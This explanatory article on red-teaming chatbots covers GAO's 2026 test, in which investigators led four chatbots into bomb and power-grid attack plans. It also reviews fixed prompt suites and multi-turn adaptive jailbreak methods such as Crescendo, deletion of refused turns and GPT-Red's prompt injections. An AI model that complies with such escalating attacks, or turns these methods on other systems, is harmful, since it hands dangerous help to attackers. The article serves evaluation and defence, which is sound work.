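# Red teaming conversational AI: adaptive multi-turn tests and fixed prompt suites

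## What red teaming a chatbot means, and two ways to do it

Red teaming a conversational AI means deliberately trying to make it do things its makers meant to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon or giving away a customer's address. Companies that build chatbots, academic researchers and government agencies do this. There are two main ways to do it. Testers can write a list of prompts beforehand, send the same list to every model and count the failures. Or a person or a second model can talk to the chatbot, choosing each message after reading the last reply.

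In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy. The GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid. It assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random and tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that the investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the test.

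GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, with a refusal, a deletion or a suspended account. The investigators got around them with techniques that the agency calls common but does not describe. Such techniques are called *jailbreaks*, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse.

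*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on the chatbots' answers, which worked. They had agreed to stop a test as soon as a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

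They also checked the chatbots' answers by interviewing experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and by visiting places the chatbots had suggested. "Viable" meant only that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not that the attack would succeed.

### An existence proof and a rate

GAO's result is an *existence proof*, meaning that one well-documented case is enough to show that a certain failure can happen. If a chatbot helps plan a bombing once, it has failed, even if it refuses a thousand times on other days. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, but fixing a weakness doesn't change the fact that the older version failed.

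A *rate*, by contrast, is an estimate of how often the failure happens under stated conditions, and GAO's test supports only a very loose one. The procedure was tried once on each chatbot and worked each time. A single success rules out very little besides a rate of zero, since even a procedure that works one time in twenty would produce it one time in twenty. The four tests together support a stronger conclusion. If they were independent and the average chance of success was below about 47%, four successes out of four would happen less than one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.049), even if the chances differed from one chatbot to the next. So the average was probably not low. But it applies to federal investigators with up to 24 working hours per chatbot and one of two goals to pursue, and is not the chance that any given dangerous question gets an answer.

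The companies' own counts look very different. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or under 1%, fell short of its current policy. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO recalled a conversation with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. Its representatives had classified about a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. Walsh responded that the investigators still got what they were after.

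These counts are compatible with GAO's because OpenAI checked each reply against its own policy, while GAO checked whether a whole test had ended with a viable plan. A few bad replies can add up to a plan, as can many replies that look harmless individually, and a count of single replies would barely reflect this. Anyone who quotes a failure rate for a chatbot needs to say what was counted and who decided what counted as a failure.

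Some of the companies' objections concern the failure rate, and others concern how much the failures matter. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the complaint that GAO had no control group, so nobody can tell whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't show that the safeguards held. GAO accepts that the information was not new and says the danger is that chatbots cut weeks or months of work to hours. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that the investigators used a paid US account, for which it has different moderation rules. If so, the result applies to Grok as paying US customers get it, and a free account elsewhere might behave differently. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, and the test's design supports that objection. Each chatbot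 faced only one of the scenarios, once, and GAO withheld which chatbot gave which result, so the test cannot be used to rank them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose that testers state their conditions as a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The first, $s$, is the criterion for success, which determines which replies count as the bad behaviour. $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over harmful requests, specifying which requests the rate covers and how much weight each one gets. $\mathcal{C}$ covers the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. A measured rate is then an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under that threat model. For GAO's test, we can fill in $s$ and some of $\mathcal{C}$. There is no real $\mathcal{D}$, because the agency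 picked two scenarios for being alarming, but an existence proof doesn't need one.

### The basic terms, in a harmless example

Suppose an online shop has an assistant on its website, with hidden instructions never to reveal a staff discount code. The shop wants to know whether customers can get the assistant to reveal it anyway.

The assistant is the *target*, the model or product under test. Here it is the whole product: the language model, the hidden instructions, settings such as how random the replies are, and any filter that screens incoming or outgoing messages. Chouldechova and colleagues write a reply as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $P$ is the prompt, $L$ the system and $\phi$ its configuration. If $\phi$ changes, the old results may no longer apply, which was the point of SpaceXAI's remark about paid accounts.

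The *goal* is the one forbidden behaviour that the test tries to obtain, here revealing the code. Testers usually write a goal as a *base prompt*, an undisguised request. The *attacker* is the person or program that writes the messages. The *judge* decides whether a reply counts as a failure of the target. The shop's judge can be a few lines of software that search each reply for the code and return 1 if it is there and 0 if it is not. This judge would miss a reply that spelled the code backwards, which the shop would certainly call a leak. The judge $J$ is therefore different from the criterion $s$, and the shop sees only the results of $J$.

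First the shop tests from a list. An employee writes 40 messages that ask for the code in different ways, and a script sends each one to a new chat. A *turn* is one message from the attacker and the target's reply. An *attempt* is one try at the goal, scored by the judge. Each attempt here is one turn, so there are 40 of each. If two replies contain the code, the *attack success rate* (ASR) per attempt is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The rate per goal is 1 out of 1, because there was only one goal and the list reached it. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives only "the success rate" is ambiguous.

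Then the shop hires a tester who reads the replies. She has a *budget* of three conversations with at most ten turns in each. The first conversation uses all ten turns without success. Early in the second, the assistant mentions that the staff code changes every month. Nobody had thought to put a question about that on the list. She follows it up, and the assistant reveals the code in the sixth turn. She has had one success in two attempts and 16 turns, and doesn't need the third conversation.

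All of this together is one *campaign*, a complete run of an adaptive procedure from a fresh start. It proves to the shop that a weakness exists, and the transcript shows where it lies. To estimate how often campaigns succeed, the shop would have to run more of them, each from a fresh start. The same tester can't start fresh, because she now knows about the monthly change and would open her second campaign with it. The shop needs new testers who have not heard of it, or a program with its memory wiped.

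Suppose the live tester runs five campaigns and gets the code in three of them. Its success rate is 60%, compared with 5% for the list, but this doesn't show that the assistant is twelve times as weak against a live tester. A campaign can run to 30 turns, while each attempt from the list gets only one. If all 40 prompts were counted as a single attempt, the list would also have succeeded, in its only attempt.

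### Having several turns is not the same as being adaptive

Unlike the list, the tester's conversation had several turns, and what she sent depended on the replies. People often use "multi-turn attack" to cover both features, but either can occur without the other. A test is *adaptive* if what the attacker sends next depends on the target's earlier replies, and *multi-turn* if the target receives more than one message in the same conversation.

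| | Messages fixed in advance | Messages chosen after reading replies |
|---|---|---|
| One message per chat | Single prompts from a list | Rewritten prompts, each sent to a fresh chat |
| Several messages per chat | Recorded conversations, replayed | A live conversation steered by the replies |

The shop's list of 40 prompts belongs in the top left corner. A list like this is a *fixed prompt suite* if the shop sends it unchanged to every assistant it tests.

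An example for the bottom left is a replay of the tester's successful six-turn conversation on a new version of the assistant. One way to replay it is to send her six messages in order and let the new assistant answer each one, but the fourth message may then refer to something this assistant never said. The other way is to supply the first five turns, including the old assistant's replies, and judge only the new assistant's answer to the sixth message. This keeps the conversation coherent, but attributes replies to the new assistant that it didn't write. Both kinds of replay count as a fixed suite, despite having several turns, because the tester's messages don't adapt to the new assistant's answers.

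People tend to overlook the top right corner, where an attacker sends a prompt, reads the refusal, rewrites the prompt and sends the new version to a fresh chat. Only the attacker has a record of the earlier attempts. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* describes attacks of this type, in which the attacker keeps rewording a prompt and judging the result until some version works. Sending the same prompt fifty times is different. One attempt may succeed because replies vary at random, but the replies don't influence the wording of the prompt.

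The shop's tester belongs in the bottom right of the table, and so does the part of GAO's test that produced the plans. Comparing a live conversation with a list of single prompts means comparing opposite corners of the table, so both properties change at once, and usually the number of tries does too. GAO's test has this problem. Its prewritten prompts failed and its improvised follow-ups succeeded. Reading the replies may have made the difference, but so may other factors. The investigators had taken the prewritten prompts from outside sources, and the companies could have prepared for any that were public. The follow-ups also involved hours of further tries.

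### Early history

In cybersecurity, a red team imitates an adversary to find weak points in an organisation's systems. GAO noted in 2024 that with generative AI the term had come to mean something closer to penetration testing, which probes the security of one system. Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for language models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to steer models towards harmful answers in conversation, then published nearly 39,000 of these attacks. At that stage, red teaming mainly produced collections of failures for developers to study and fix. Standard suites followed, with AdvBench in 2023 and then HarmBench and JailbreakBench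 in 2024. With a shared list of forbidden behaviours, researchers could report a percentage for each model and each method of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same shift from qualitative findings to rates, which people now routinely use to argue that one system is safer than another.

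## How a fixed prompt suite works and what it can measure

The online shop's 40 messages were a very small fixed prompt suite. Public suites contain hundreds or thousands of prompts covering many kinds of harm, but people build and run them in much the same way. They choose the harms, write the prompts, freeze the list, send it to every target under the same settings, judge the replies and combine the verdicts into a score.

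### From a list of harms to a score

The makers of a suite must first decide what counts as harm. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They had GPT-4 summarize the policies, then wrote requests by hand that a model could not fulfil without breaking a law or a widely held norm. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, wrote its own standard for a suite called AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard's 12 hazards, from violent crime to defamation, and defines acceptable and unacceptable replies for each. Under these definitions, medical, legal, financial or election advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and graders must ignore whether it is true, so a model could do well in that category while giving bad medical advice.

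The next step is to write the prompts. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 harmful requests, most of them generated by a language model. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), AdvBench's makers wrote 50 by hand, then showed five at a time to a language model without safety training, asking for ten more each time. MLCommons paid three suppliers to produce 24,000 new prompts, split evenly between a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. The suppliers wrote from the viewpoint of two imaginary users, a naive one who asks outright and a more knowledgeable one who tries a simple pretext. They did not write as an expert attacker who adjusts to the model's replies.

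HarmBench has 510 requests, 110 of which come with an image. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are short and resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 refer to an accompanying passage of background material. HarmBench includes the last group because people can already fulfil many simpler requests with a search engine. Using Google, one of the researchers could fulfil 10 of 20 random AdvBench requests but none of 20 random requests with background material. The team also removed or changed requests that many people might make for good reasons. For instance, a request for encryption code could come from a security engineer or from someone writing ransomware.

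A benchmark can fix the exact messages, as AILuminate does, or only the goals, as HarmBench does. Each attack method turns HarmBench's goals into its own prompts. "Tested on HarmBench" can therefore mean that testers sent its requests as written, which is a fixed prompt suite, or that they gave the requests to an attacker that reads the replies, which is an adaptive test on a fixed list of goals.

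Testers also have to keep the settings the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that where testers cut off a reply could change the success rate by up to 30% when it was measured with the simple text-matching judges of earlier papers. They cut off every reply at 512 tokens (word fragments) and made each target always choose its most probable next token, so that replies would not vary at random.

Finally, a judge marks each reply and the testers average the marks. In the notation of the shop example, with one prompt per goal and $N$ prompts,

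$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(L(P_i;\phi)\big).$$

HarmBench uses a language model trained to judge responses, except for copyrighted text, where software checks for the protected words. AILuminate combines the judgments of several models and assigns one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall. A plain average like the one above gives every prompt the same weight, so if a suite has equal numbers of prompts on defamation and chemical weapons, the two count equally toward the score.

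### A cyber misuse suite from 2026

Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and public agencies, ran a suite of this kind in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the suite's 1,849 prompts, all written by people and each sent as a single message. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

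An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst of the six tested. It produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or more than 800. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each. These large gaps show that someone who simply asks for help with a cyberattack will get far more help from some models than from others.

The best models' results are weaker evidence of how those models would handle a patient attacker. Oathout and colleagues themselves point out that attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless. They recommend scoring whole conversations and testing models as coding agents that write and run code, neither of which a single-message suite does.

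A list of harmful prompts also cannot detect a model that refuses too much, because attacks on a model that refused everything would have a success rate of zero. For this reason, *JailbreakBench* (2024) matches its 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. Scale's testers also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Such refusals matter especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

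### What freezing makes possible

Before standard suites existed, researchers could hardly compare their results. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming, with little overlap between the methods compared. With a frozen suite, another laboratory can repeat a test and should get about the same result if the target and the judge are also unchanged. A suite also takes little time or labour to run, because people write the prompts once and software does the rest. By contrast, one attack method in HarmBench took 20 minutes of computing on a specialised chip to produce a single prompt against a small model.

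A less obvious advantage is that every model faces the same items, so testers can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that the old version of a chatbot fails on 20 of 400 prompts and the new version on 30. If these were two separate samples of 400, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. But suppose the prompts are identical and both versions fail on the same 18. Then the new version has fixed two failures and introduced 12. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as two to 12 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the paired comparison gives much stronger evidence that the new version is worse. (Both calculations assume that the prompts are unrelated to each other.)

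The developers also know which 12 prompts to look at. This makes fixed suites a good fit for *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. The shop could send its 40 messages to every new version of its assistant overnight.

### Prompts that are not harmful, or not different

A high success rate is a concern only if the replies would do harm. For a large comparison of jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

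Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many contained no request for anything forbidden. One adult content prompt was a request for tips on using dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts on "political activities" with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Only one was clearly a request for something the policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly within the rules. Many were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, with no request to do it and no campaign named. Llama 3 answered one of these by offering to help and asking for details. It refused the one prompt that clearly broke the policy.

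Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. But only one of the ten prompts is a clear violation, so a model could refuse it, answer the other nine and still have a 90% success rate recorded against it. Seven more prompts are borderline, and even if a stricter reader counted those as violations, the remaining two would not belong in the set.

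Comparisons between categories are doubtful because nobody has calibrated how hard the prompts are. If the hate speech prompts are harder than the adult content prompts, for example, a difference in scores may come from the prompts rather than the model.

Repetition is another problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's items are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its near-copies, so refusing all 520 items is much weaker evidence than it seems. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had also noticed repetition in AdvBench and in another set, BeaverTails.

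Suites also borrow requests from each other. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on all three suites are partly the same result counted more than once. Borrowed requests also carry over their original makers' idea of harm, which the interviewed practitioners rarely questioned.

### Distance from real use

Even a suite of harmful and varied prompts may not resemble what people type into chatbots. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection. On a measure based on word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A second measure, which used a neural network to represent meaning, gave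 almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

It's unclear how much this matters. Most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, so prompts about crimes ought to look different from ordinary queries. AdvBench's near-copies would also raise the similarity within the benchmarks. Kaur cautions that ordinary use is not attack traffic. A suite could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. To check, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none.

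But she also makes a logical point that doesn't depend on any similarity score. A result of no harmful replies on a suite limits a model's failure rate only for prompts drawn in the same way. The model's failures might all come from a kind of request that is common in use but almost absent from the suite. To apply the result to real use, we need a reason to think the suite resembles real use in the ways that matter, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't provide one.

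### Training on the test, and measuring the wrong thing

Once a suite is public, its prompts can end up in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intends it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that tests two versions of a system on the same benchmark, without knowing that the developers trained the second version on it. Although the procedure is identical both times, the scores aren't comparable, because the second version may have learned little beyond refusing those particular prompts. This is a problem for regression testing, which depends on reusing the same prompts.

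HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. This only works if people follow them. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret and publishes only a tenth of the practice set. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to look for signs that a model has adapted to the old ones. It keeps the judging models secret too, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe.

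Secrecy, however, prevents outsiders from checking the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the faults in the 160 prompts because they could read them, but with a hidden set, outsiders must trust the makers' checks. For AILuminate, these included having 15 volunteers each look at 30 to 50 prompts to see whether they were realistic. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep the hidden sets, which would at least separate the people who hold the prompts from the companies whose models are being tested.

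Safety scores may also rise simply because models get more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score, using the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of results that differs most between models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

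On about half of the safety benchmarks, scores largely rose with the models' capability. The correlation between score and capability was 0.815 for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, and 0.655 for AdvGLUE, which adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language tasks. A company could raise its score on either by building a bigger model and then describe the gain as progress on safety.

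But this criticism doesn't apply to every fixed set. Ren and colleagues ran three sets of jailbreak prompts on HarmBench's requests and found correlations between capability and resistance of −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, somewhat worse at resisting them. These were *transfer attacks*, prepared in advance without targeting the model being tested, so fixed prompts alone don't make a benchmark's scores rise with capability. More capable models naturally do better on ANLI and AdvGLUE because those benchmarks test whether a model gets the right answer, while a jailbreak test measures whether it refuses.

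HarmBench's scoring helps to separate safety from general ability. If a model tries to write malicious code and the code doesn't work, the attack still counts as a success, so a model doesn't score as safer because it codes badly. Copyright requests are an exception, because the attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the text. The success rate on these requests rose for the largest models, probably because smaller ones hadn't memorized the text. All of these results come from models of 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be different now. A low correlation with general ability shows only that a benchmark measures something else, not that it measures safety well.

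### Recorded conversations

Most of these suites use one message per chat. Others contain whole conversations, and the best known of them, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), comes from live attacks by people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 537 successful conversations with 2,912 attacker messages, based on 240 HarmBench requests. Researchers can apply for access to the attackers' messages, but the team removed the models' replies for safety reasons, so anyone who replays MHJ has to send the old messages and let the new target generate its own replies.

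MultiBreak is much larger, with 10,389 conversations of two to six turns on 2,665 different harmful goals. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, trained language models to write all of the attacker's messages in advance. They tried each script on several open models and kept it if it stayed close to the original goal and succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. If the results differed between models or judges, another model rewrote the script for a second try. The team discarded the remaining failures and trained the script-writing models again on the successes.

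On GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak's scripts succeeded 75% of the time according to one judge, compared with 40% for MHJ. This is evidence that scripts chosen on small open models also work on a commercial one. The 75% rate doesn't show how often GPT-4.1-mini would comply with harmful requests in a typical conversation, because most conversations haven't been filtered this way.

Both suites have the same mismatch that the shop would have if it replayed its tester's messages to a new assistant. MHJ's attackers were responding to particular models, and a new model may refuse where the old one helped. MultiBreak's scripts were produced without real replies to respond to. In some of the published examples, the last message thanks the model for its information or asks it to summarise steps that it has supposedly explained. If the model refused earlier, there is nothing to summarise. A live attacker would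 notice this and try something else, but the script continues unchanged. The model may then refuse partly because the message makes no sense, and the test records this as safe behaviour. The test could also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model accepts the false claim that it has already helped.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally their scripted conversations flowed, then converted the ratings to a 0–1 scale. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the scripts scored 0.947, compared with 0.879 for a method that writes its messages during the conversation. With a small Llama model as the target, the scripts scored 0.706 and the live method scored 0.756. The ratings suggest that most scripts hold together reasonably well. However, RedQueen, an older suite that fills in fixed templates, got the highest rating with both targets, so the ratings may reflect smooth wording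 more than real responsiveness.

The mismatch probably affects some models more than others. Song and colleagues observed that the Llama model tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, while GPT-4.1-mini often keeps talking after a warning, which gives the next scripted message something to connect to. The same messages can therefore produce quite different conversations, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison of two models partly measures how well each model's style of reply suits the script.

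## How an adaptive multi-turn test works

The shop's tester noticed a remark about the monthly code and built her next questions on it. A program that does the same needs rules for writing messages, rating replies and choosing what to do next. Published methods combine such rules in very different ways, which makes them hard to compare. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took apart five of these methods and rebuilt each from the same five kinds of part.

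### The loop and its five parts

Let $x$ be the goal, $\mathcal{M}$ the target and $H_{t-1}$ the conversation before turn $t$, including the target's replies. The attacker can't see inside the target and has only its replies to work from. A run goes as follows:

1. Choose a *strategy*, $\pi$, which is the general line of the conversation, such as a persona or an order of topics. Start with an empty conversation.
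2. *Prompt generation*, $\mathcal{G}$, produces the next message from the strategy, the goal, the conversation so far and the earlier scores: $q_t \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t})$. The symbol $\sim$ means that chance plays a part, so a second run may produce a different message.
3. Send the message to the target along with the conversation so far, and receive a reply: $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$.
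4. *Evaluation*, $\mathcal{E}$, scores the reply against the goal: $e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$. The score may be a plain yes or no, or a grade.
5. *Flow control*, $\mathcal{C}$, picks the next action: $a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t)$. The attack can advance to the next turn, retry this one, go back to an earlier one, restart with an empty conversation, or stop.
6. On a retry, *refinement*, $\mathcal{U}$, rewrites the message in the light of its score, $q_t \leftarrow \mathcal{U}(q_t, e_t)$, and the loop returns to step 3.

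The run ends when the evaluator reports a success or the budget is used up.

The evaluator's scores guide the attack, and in many tests they also determine whether it succeeded. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that a real attacker would not usually have these scores. The shop's script, for instance, contains the real discount code, so it can check for a match at once, while a customer would have to try the code at the checkout. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) avoided this advantage by showing the attacker only the target's replies.

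### Nine calls for one discount code

Suppose the shop replaces its tester with a program. Its strategy is to ask about staff benefits in general and then move gradually towards the code. A language model grades each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the code itself). The program may hold two conversations of up to four turns each, retry each turn once, and call the target at most ten times in all.

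| Call | Conversation | Turn | The assistant's reply | Score | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Describes staff benefits in general | 2 | Advance |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Mentions a staff code that changes monthly | 3 | Advance |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Refuses to give the code | 1 | Retry |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Refuses again | 1 | Go back to turn 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Talks about public sales instead | 2 | Restart |
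| 6 | 2 | 1 | Explains how codes work at the checkout | 2 | Advance |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Refuses to discuss staff codes | 1 | Retry |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | Describes what a staff code looks like | 4 | Advance |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | Reveals the code | 5 | Stop |

The assistant answered nine messages, but the transcript of the successful conversation contains only three turns (calls 6, 8 and 9). With a limit of eight calls, the same program would have failed. Zhang and colleagues call each exchange with the target an *interaction* and cap interactions separately from turns, because a method that retries can make many more calls than its transcript shows.

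The program also calls one model to write the nine messages and another to grade the nine replies. These calls cost money, but only calls to the target provide new information about it. If the program keeps the first conversation in memory during the second, the two conversations are attempts within one campaign.

### Planned messages and responsive ones

Zhang and colleagues distinguish methods that plan their messages before the conversation from methods that write each message after reading the last reply. Two of their five methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, are of the second kind. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), moves in small steps from a harmless question towards the goal. X-Teaming, which Rahman, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *X-Teaming* (2025), uses several models that work together.

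The other three methods plan first but are still adaptive, because they refine the attack and control its flow in response to the replies. Chain of Attack, for example, measures how close each reply comes to the goal, then compares this with the previous reply and with the reply the target gives without the earlier conversation. The attack advances if the new reply is closer than both, goes back if it is further away than both, and otherwise retries.

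Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained an attacker that ignores the replies altogether. Given a goal, it writes all the messages at once,

$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim \mathcal{A}(x),$$

and the test sends them in order, whatever the target answers. SEMA is therefore multi-turn but not adaptive, so its successes show what several turns can do without anyone reading the replies.

Planning the messages without seeing the target's replies makes the search smaller. Each extra turn multiplies the possible conversations, because many replies and follow-up messages are possible, but the planner has to search only the messages. It also needs fewer calls to the target, and evasive replies can't lead it away from its goal. SEMA did benefit from replies during training, when its plans ran against a small Llama model and the successful ones shaped later plans.

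The drawbacks of planners, which don't read the target's replies, led much the same team to build a successor that does. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEMA-Auto* that a planner can't change course or detect when it has succeeded, so it wastes turns and may even push the target back into refusing. Against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEMA-Auto needed three turns on average, while the best planner always used seven and succeeded less often.

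### Taking back a refused message

Through a typical API, the interface that lets software use a model, the attacker's program sends the whole conversation with every call. If the target refuses a message, the program can leave that exchange out of the next call. The target then answers as if it had never refused, while the attacker still has a record of the refusal.

In Crescendo's automated version, when a separate model detects a refusal, the program deletes the exchange from the target's copy of the conversation but keeps the question in the attacker's copy, marked as refused. A run has ten rounds and at most ten such deletions, and each task gets ten independent runs. In the published algorithm, read literally, a refused question uses up one of the ten rounds, so a run asks at most ten questions. A version that didn't count refusals as rounds would allow twenty, and its users could still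 describe it as a ten-round test. Limits can also differ between implementations of the same method. For *PsychoPass* (2026), researchers ran the version of Crescendo in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, with eight turns and counted a success once the score reached 0.8 out of 1.

Deletion helps more on some tasks than on others. With GPT-4 as the target and no deletion, Crescendo succeeded every time on one misinformation task but did poorly on a hate speech task. Doubling the number of rounds made up for only part of the loss.

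People using a chat app can't always remove a refused message from the conversation. In the Crescendo paper's manual tests, testers edited refused messages where the interface let them, as ChatGPT and Gemini did, and otherwise had to start a new chat. A result that depends on deletion therefore applies to attackers with API access or an edit button. The provider still receives the refused messages, so a system that monitors the whole account could detect a pattern that includes messages no longer in the model's context.

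*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended deletion to turns that merely made no progress. In its method, a model scores each reply from 0 to 100, and the program keeps a turn only if its score beats the best so far. Another model maintains a short note on what the attacker has tried, why it failed and what is left to try. The attacker writes its next message from this note, without seeing the transcript. Deleted exchanges still count towards a limit of 20 calls per run.

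The team tested three altered versions to see which part mattered. One never deleted a turn. Another had no note and deleted failed turns from the attacker's record as well as the target's. The third also had no note, but it gave the attacker the evaluator's reasons for rejecting each turn. Most of the gain came from keeping the rejected turns in the attacker's memory, which makes sense because an attacker with no record of a failure may well repeat it. However, requiring ever higher scores stalled the attack once a reply had scored near the top of the scale, because hardly anything could beat it.

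Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) argue in *There are Levels to It* that methods which try each prompt without the earlier conversation inflate the success rate, because the target lacks the context it needs to resist the attack. In their own tests, the target always receives the full conversation. The same objection applies to deleted turns, but whether it counts against a test depends on which threat the test claims to measure. An attacker using an API can erase the history, so a test of that threat should allow deletion, but a test of a chat app that doesn't let users edit the conversation should not.

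### What the attacker learns between conversations

Memory can also carry over from one conversation to the next. The automated Crescendo clears both copies of the history before each run but uses the same instructions every time. At the other extreme, OpenAI built an attacker that practises on the target. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it mainly to write *prompt injections*, instructions planted in material that a target reads, such as a web page or an email. They also trained it partly on conversations meant to get past a model's refusals.

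GPT-Red can send a draft to the target, study the response, revise the draft and try again. It then submits one final attack, and only that one counts. Reporting the submission as a single attempt would hide the practice, so Wallace and colleagues plot success against the number of calls to the target. In one exercise, GPT-Red worked through ten data-theft tasks and carried lessons from each to the next. The team ran the exercise three times from a fresh start, which makes three campaigns rather than thirty separate tests.

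A trained attacker may have learnt from thousands of conversations before the test begins. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, sort methods by what they take from the target:

- Some use only what their designers already know, so they produce the same tests for every target.
- *Offline* methods use replies from the target, but not to improve the very messages that drew those replies.
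- *Online* methods write a message, see how the target responds, and learn to write better ones.

Zhang and colleagues use "offline" and "online" differently, to mean planning the messages before the conversation and writing them during it. A prompted model that simply reads the earlier replies before writing its next message is online in their sense but offline in Huang and colleagues' sense.

Huang and colleagues count every distinct query that a method sends to the target, which for their online method came to a few thousand. That number is less daunting if the attacker can apply what it has learnt to other goals. A tester who trains an attacker on the target but reports only the queries made in the final test leaves out most of the effort.

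### Kinds of attacker

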